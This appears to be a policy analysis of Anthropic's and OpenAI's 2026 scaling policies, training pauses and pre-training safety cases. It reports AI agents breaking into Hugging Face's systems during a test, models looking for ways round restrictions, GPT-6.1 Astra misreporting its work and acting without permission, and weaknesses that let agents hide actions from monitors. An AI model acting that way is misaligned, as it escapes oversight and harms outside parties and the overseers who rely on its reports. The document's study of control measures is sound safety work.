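The first applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

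The second clause applies if rivals have such models or soon will. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all these rivals can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The third clause applies if a competitor has adopted a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

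| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can show it is safe | Yes, until its protection matches theirs |
| At least one will soon have such a model and cannot show it is safe | No |
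| Too little evidence to tell | No, unless the company's best judgement puts it in one of the first two rows |

The third row describes the race that safety advocates have worried about since 2023. In that race, neither of Anthropic's commitments applies, even if only one careless rival is close behind.

Under the 2025 policy, missing evidence about a model counted in favour of caution. The fourth row reverses that default, since in Appendix A missing evidence about rivals usually counts against a delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The appendix does not assign anyone outside the company to decide, and elsewhere the policy leaves judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

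Even the first clause may rarely apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei thinks leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that believes this will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

Anthropic's policy never forbids a pause. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* therefore went too far in telling readers that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made explicit that a pause was still possible, stating that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well, but it gave no test for when the company would do so.

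### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first difficulty was that its tests no longer gave clear results. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher at the company. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

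This evidence is good, but it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. The old policy already called for applying the stronger safeguards when results were unclear, as the company did with Claude Opus 4. Unclear results trigger the safeguards more often, which makes this approach more burdensome but not unworkable. The rewrite also removed this threshold just as the company was finding it hard to say that its models were below it.

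Anthropic also blamed governments, complaining, as quoted by City AM, that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. California, New York and the EU had passed laws by then, but none required Anthropic's competitors to convince an outside body that a model was safe before training it. Anthropic was right that it could not count on the law to stop its competitors, but its 2023 promise had not depended on legal limits on them.

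A third reason was that one developer could not guarantee the highest safeguards alone. For the most capable models, the policy recommends security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The standard depends on which attackers are outside a common safety regime, so developers that joined one would no longer have to guard against theft by each other, which would make the task somewhat easier. But the recommendation also covers hostile states, insiders and misaligned models, and a company can work on its defences against these without its rivals' help. The policy gives no estimate of cost or feasibility to show that one company could not meet the standard.

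Finally, Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky had raised a similar worry in 2023. The argument is serious, but in February 2026 it was a forecast, since Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also applies better to misuse of a rival's model, which a pause at Anthropic would not prevent, than to the theft or escape of a model that Anthropic would otherwise have built.

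### The charge of broken promises

Williams and Freund described the rewrite as a major update, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since the company can change it at any time and judges its own arguments, he thought everything depended on trusting the company.

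A spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy quickly. That is true, but it does not fully answer the complaint. A promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment came closer. People who had joined or defended the company because of the promise could reasonably feel misled, even though no clause forbade the change.

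Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the rewrite in a list of actions that made him doubt the company's intentions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Amodei answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biology questions and its delay of the Mythos model. Thezvi accepted that these had cost the company a good deal. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but predicting what it will do next time still depends on judging its character, because the policy no longer determines what it will do.

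Peter Wildeford, another critic whom thezvi cites, proposed a fairer test than the change of wording. He thought Anthropic's experiment in self-governance would largely have failed if the company didn't follow its own recommendations for the industry while it was in the lead.

### The August Risk Report

The first Risk Report, in February, rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in May and did not think the report adequately supported it.

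Anthropic published the second report, which ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, on 14 August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. It also raised its assessment of the risk from known types of weapon, after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

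That gap is awkward for the new policy because classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. But the public learned of the gap from a document that the earlier policy did not require. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong about them. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but he would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

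SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the report also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Two more internal models finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Reports published every three to six months can easily miss a whole generation of models. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a published discussion within 30 days, but that period begins only when Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significant additional risk.

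Outside reviewers worked under varying conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of their review for METR. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Still, a review on these terms would not meet the policy's standard for compulsory reviews, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

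### A threshold that nobody could place

The most contested part of the August report concerned the speed of AI progress. Version 3.0 had set the research threshold at a model that could compress into one year what would have been two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress.

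Either of two conditions now meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. As in version 2.0, doubling the rate means squaring a normal year's gain, so in Anthropic's example a 9-fold gain becomes 81-fold.

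In August Anthropic said publicly that it had sped up by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version called a factor above two plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

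METR also spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. The Indian Express reports the study's main result, that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The threshold of two lies well inside that interval. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, so the distinction in version 3.1 matters a great deal in practice.

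The choice of baseline also matters. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Suppose the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, with AI accounting for 0.8 of the increase. Today's pace is then double the earlier pace, but only about 1.7 times the pace of 1.2 expected today without AI. Adding the causes this way may misstate how they combine, but it shows how two people could accept the same data and disagree about the threshold. According to Zinner, the policy uses both kinds of comparison.

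Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take the placement of an important threshold largely on trust.

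### November 2026: the threshold takes effect

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its decision appeared in the prospectus. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress, and on 10 November that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected trend.

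Acting on a forecast is one of the better features of the new policy. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had once failed to notice one until afterwards. But the company did not say which future models it meant, how large an acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement.

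Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news brief, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before the share sale. The company's column of the table lists what this part requires. Anthropic must pursue unconventional security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search those logs for threats from staff or other models. It must test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings. Its own testers must be better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty, and it must report on all of this, subject to outside review.

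Several of these measures were already under way, and the October result on jailbreaks had met one of them, at least for biological weapons. None requires the company to pause. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it imposed safeguards on a particular model before release, whereas the 2026 activation applied to the company's research as a whole. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

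One of those implications may be that Appendix A now applies. Its first two clauses concern highly capable models, and the first includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". With a finding based on future models, the company seems close to meeting that condition and may already meet it. Whether the appendix applies would then depend on the evidence about rivals. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its staff had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to have had clear evidence that no competitor was near.

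The Future of Life Institute protested on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. Techkoll reports that the institute's statement condemned Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and called for limits on the company's political influence. The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, as well as co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

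The account of what Anthropic told investors in private is Tegmark's claim, but Anthropic did warn them in its prospectus that its research might become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had announced that it was at the most dangerous threshold in its policy, and the policy let it carry on.

### What would stop a training run now

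The new policy has no compute trigger, whereas version 1.0 required tests even in the middle of a training run. It ties reports to the calendar, to releases and to the company's judgement of its internal models, so Anthropic could finish a pretraining run before any assessment of the resulting model was due.

| Trigger | What the policy requires | Does it require a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months since the last Risk Report | A new report | No |
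| Release of a significantly more capable model | A published discussion of how it changes the last report | No |
| Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significant additional risk | A published discussion within 30 days | No |
| The research threshold | Security research, logging, alignment tests, reviewed reports | No |
| A highly capable model and a clear lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
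| A highly capable model, and rivals that can all show strong safety | Protection at least equal to theirs | Yes, until it matches them |

Except in the cases in the last two rows, the company's leaders decide whether to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Missing evidence about one model would not meet that condition. In the same month, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Version 3.1 allowed the delay, but no clause clearly required it.

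A court might not be able to enforce even the two clauses that require a delay. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document. Calvin thinks nothing in that document binds the company's internal use of its models.

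## The training pauses of 2026 and what set them off

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted, delayed or cancelled work on frontier models at least seven times. A responsible scaling policy is meant to cause a pause when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability before its safeguards are ready. Only one pause, at OpenAI in August, clearly happened for that reason. Most of the others came after models had acted outside their limits.

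### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, covers three kinds of ability, which are making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks (the category that mattered in 2026), and speeding up AI research. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

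| Level | What the model can do | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Security controls; protection against a misaligned model if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

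OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any internal agent that is substantially more capable than earlier ones. It tests a model earlier in development only if it forecasts a severe risk at that stage.

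In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that would end a halt at the Critical level. It expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it called the framework a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards did not say how much assurance OpenAI needed.

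The framework has a competitor clause whose default is the opposite of Anthropic's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI does not know what its rivals are doing, it must keep its safeguards. OpenAI's announcements that August and September do not mention the clause.

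### The Hugging Face incident and the first halts

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being told to. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks, and an internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour. It had noticed related behaviour in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI wrote that earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the restriction.

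On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer.

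That run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. The company had isolated its research jobs more strictly from the internet and from each other, and had extended its monitoring, which previously did not cover every test and training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, if the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, which applies the default of a safety-before-scaling rule to a single job.

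OpenAI gave somewhat different accounts of why it had acted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's later account also describes the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The hold on the largest run had more than one cause, because that run was for future versions of Astra, an unreleased model that had meanwhile raised a different concern.

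OpenAI's framework did not require a pause after an incident. If the company found reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected, it had to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient, but it could continue training while it did so.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had voluntarily informed the White House, and suggested that no frontier developer had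 previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The framework worked fairly well here. OpenAI had written down a threshold before it needed one, and it acted within a day of deciding that the model might have reached it. It also treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

The halt was narrower than the framework's wording suggests. The framework said to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI could answer that the rating was only a possibility on 7 August, and that the framework asked for additional safeguards, not a halt, when a model was merely forecast to reach Critical. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had safeguards that it considered sufficient, so it never had to declare that it had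 a Critical model without them, which was the situation the halt was meant to address.

OpenAI published the confirmation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

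The rating did not cause a new halt. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring for the other 8.5 per cent. In another OpenAI test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test modelled on one incident is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident. OpenAI released Astra later that month.

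Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The 1 September announcement does not mention a finished revision, so OpenAI seems to have reached its highest level before completing the update it had promised to make first.

### Whether the threshold came before the harm

OpenAI maintains that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but Axios reported that another internal model from the same family had gained unauthorised access in a separate test. As far as is publicly known, the threshold came in time for Astra, but it came too late to prevent models that OpenAI had not rated Critical from breaking into another firm weeks earlier.

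The break-in exposed a gap that a more capable model could also have used. A defender of the framework could argue that the incident was far below the harm the framework was meant to prevent, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describes the incidents at several companies since July as having had no significant consequences so far, but that may have been luck. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in. However, the agents broke in during a test, and at the High level most of the framework's protections were required only before release.

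The test was part of the search for dangerous abilities. Such tests are most informative when testers give the model tools and encourage it to try hard, but these conditions also make the tests riskier as models improve. A developer that waits for the result before adding strong containment acts too late.

### The September pause and the shelved model

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a configuration error gave a research model at OpenAI limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models around 20 September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

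Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up some services, and OpenAI fixed these. It also barred internet access and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. The company concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. That is a modest standard because it leaves open routes that take more effort, and the persistent models had already shown such effort. The August requirements had also seemed sufficient when OpenAI restarted the large run.

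On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor, Astra, on alignment tests. The new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

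The host of an NPR interview, carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, confused OpenAI's two September decisions, which were to give up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause training of other models. OpenAI told the Journal that Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. Giving up the release did not mean that OpenAI had stopped scaling, since it hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

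Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That reason explains the decision without a capability threshold, but the framework might have led to the same result. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably shared its predecessor's cyber abilities, and a Critical model needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions as well as against misuse. It is harder to show that those safeguards work when a model often exceeds its instructions.

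### The internal warnings

The New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face incident to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

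Other staff had raised similar concerns for months, and two employees said that OpenAI dismissed them or acted too slowly. Outside researchers who found security flaws described a similar response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company took such reports seriously, had internal channels for them and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

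The employees were anonymous, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered all tool use, which supports the substance of the warning. The framework allowed any employee to raise a concern about a possible violation. It did not make such a concern grounds for stopping a test, so the executives who wanted the release on time could decide whether the warning justified a delay.

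### Anthropic's halts

Four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, reported unplanned or forbidden actions by models under test that summer. In a post at the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's later delay had a different cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's statement of 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed at least six weeks to work on both. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress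 by January.

The delay stopped work before pretraining, when there were no new weights to steal, though some headlines described it as postponing a release. It did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic announced in the same month that it had reached its threshold for automated research, but the passage does not connect the two.

The decision partly resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, because training waited until the safeguards improved. It also resembles a safety-before-scaling rule, except that Anthropic set the standard, judged its own progress and could change its mind.

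### Sorting the pauses by cause

| When and who | What stopped | For how long | Cause | Did the company's policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Research jobs with code or internet tools; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the training | Incident | No |
| Summer, OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Incident and possible threshold | Possibly |
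| 7 August, OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Different for each job; many still on hold on 18 August | Possible threshold | Yes |
| Summer, Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Incidents, most likely | No clear requirement |
| About 20 September, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Incident | No |
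| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Failed alignment tests | Possibly |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Precaution | No clear requirement |

The policies as written would have produced one of these seven halts, or three on a generous reading. The count is rough because OpenAI's summer measures overlapped and could be divided differently. Even so, capability thresholds account for a minority of the halts and for none of those that followed an incident.

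The thresholds still have a use. A threshold for catastrophic ability should rarely be reached, and the incidents involved a different failure, in which models not yet at the highest level escaped weak containment. But the incidents suggest that a policy triggered only by capability is incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to improvise when an incident occurred. They could have written down in advance which kinds of incident would stop which work and what conditions had to be met before it restarted. In September OpenAI published guidelines for training runs that included escalation after misalignment incidents.

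Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thought OpenAI was assuming that its reinforcement learning had to go ahead and then trying to keep incidents to a minimum. He thought OpenAI should not be allowed to train until it could guarantee that the training would not interfere with other businesses, and that the difficulty of doing so was OpenAI's problem. This rule would require evidence of safety before scaling, but only for a narrow and fairly measurable kind of harm. It would have been much easier to apply than a demand for proof that a model is safe in general, though a guarantee based on the August safeguards would have been wrong by September.

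### What rivals did, and what the pauses cost

Rivals did not stop when OpenAI did. In August, PYMNTS ran an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In late September, thezvi thought Anthropic was ahead and could wait until after the end of the year to release a new top-level model, unless somebody caught up. Google then released its Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

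OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. The company also cancelled a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept the base model.

The delay took both staff and time away from Anthropic's work on its models. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

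The pauses set the companies back, but they lasted only weeks. Anthropic's delay, the longest known, had not ended by early December. These episodes show that a company can stop briefly while its rivals continue, but they provide no evidence that one would stop for the months or years that a serious alignment problem might take to solve.

### What outsiders could not check

The companies made all seven decisions themselves. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI attributed its decisions to "we" and did not name the person or committee responsible. The Times reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, were responsible for many daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Florida's attorney general tried to impose a halt from outside by asking a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third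 parties had approved its guardrails, but thezvi was unsure that the case had merit.

OpenAI did not give the exact dates of its two-week pause or list the runs it affected. It described the security work required before restarting, but published no score or test that outsiders could use to check whether it had met those requirements. The only public evidence of Anthropic's delay is the company's own statement that it would otherwise have started pretraining in November.

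Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

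Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told NPR that companies were improvising because nobody had a settled science of safe development. She supported independent auditors with access to internal documents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to allow. But as long as the arrangement was voluntary, she said, the auditors would be somewhat "at the mercy of the company".

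## Safety cases before a training run

After each pause in 2026, OpenAI restarted training once its own staff judged the new safeguards good enough. At the end of September, during the second pause, the company published guidelines for justifying such a judgement in writing before a run goes ahead. Engineers call this written argument a safety case. A developer that requires one for every large training run, and stops when it does not have one, is following a safety-before-scaling rule, whatever its policy is called.

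### How the method works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. A safety case begins with a claim about one system in stated conditions, for example that a reactor will stay cool after an earthquake of a certain size. The argument then divides this into smaller claims about the pumps, the backup power and the operators, and explains why the main claim follows if the smaller ones are true. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, failure records or calculations.

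Someone who did not write the case then challenges it, looking for hazards the author missed and tests that do not support the claims they are cited for. In Britain, the company that operates a nuclear plant writes the case and a government regulator assesses it. The challenge is necessary because the author usually wants the plant to open.

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it would not cause one even though it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A responsible scaling policy relies on the first argument until a model nears a threshold. In April, Akash Wasil, Clymer and others proposed "affirmative safety", under which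 developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities kept risks below a regulator's limits. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, applied safety cases to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

None of this early work claimed that a developer could already write a convincing safety case for a dangerous model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote its 2024 sketches to map open problems and uncertainties, and warned against expecting high confidence from them. It thought most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments, however well organized the argument was.

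### A case for two weeks of training

Suppose a developer has a model that writes and runs code, and wants to continue the model's reinforcement learning for two more weeks. The top claim in the developer's safety case is that the run is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company's research systems during that time. Three smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
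|---|---|---|
| The training does not teach the model to get round restrictions | Reviews of the training tasks and the scoring; the behaviour of copies saved earlier in the run | Tasks on which the model scored higher by breaking a restriction |
| If the model tries to get out, the research systems will hold it | Repeated attempts by the company's strongest models to break out | A working route to the internet |
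| If the model gets out, staff will stop it before it does serious harm | Drills and replays of past incidents, with the time each response took | An escape the monitors missed, or harm that came faster than the response |

Serious harm occurs only if all three protections fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 1 in 10 chance of trying to escape, an attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding, and staff have a 1 in 20 chance of reacting too late. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000. But a model that is clever enough to get past the containment may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If staff would react too late to half of such escapes, the chance of harm rises to 1 in 1,000. The first estimate would then be too low by a factor of ten, even if every test result were accurate, because it wrongly assumed that the failures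 were independent.

The case also gives no reason to think that the finished model would be safe to release or that its weights would be secure against theft.

### OpenAI's September guidelines

According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require a documented safety argument before any frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, which correspond to the three claims in the example.

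In alignment training, staff and AI agents check the training tasks for faults, especially ones that allow reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way nobody intended. They also adjust the graders, the systems that score the model's work, to penalise reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before it acts. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave out the reasoning but keep the behaviour. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.

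To test containment, the company's teams use saved copies of the model in training to attack their own research systems. They must first analyse whether the attack is safe to run, since it might succeed. They also attack every service the model could access, such as a stored copy of web pages. The company keeps records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, so that investigators can trust them later.

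The monitors should miss as little as possible. An urgent alert goes to a person on call, and if nobody acknowledges it within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The automatic pause works even when staff are asleep or busy, whereas OpenAI's August rule relied on staff to pause an activity when they could not show that an alert was false.

Under the guidelines, after the training team has written its case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that identifies flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must answer this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

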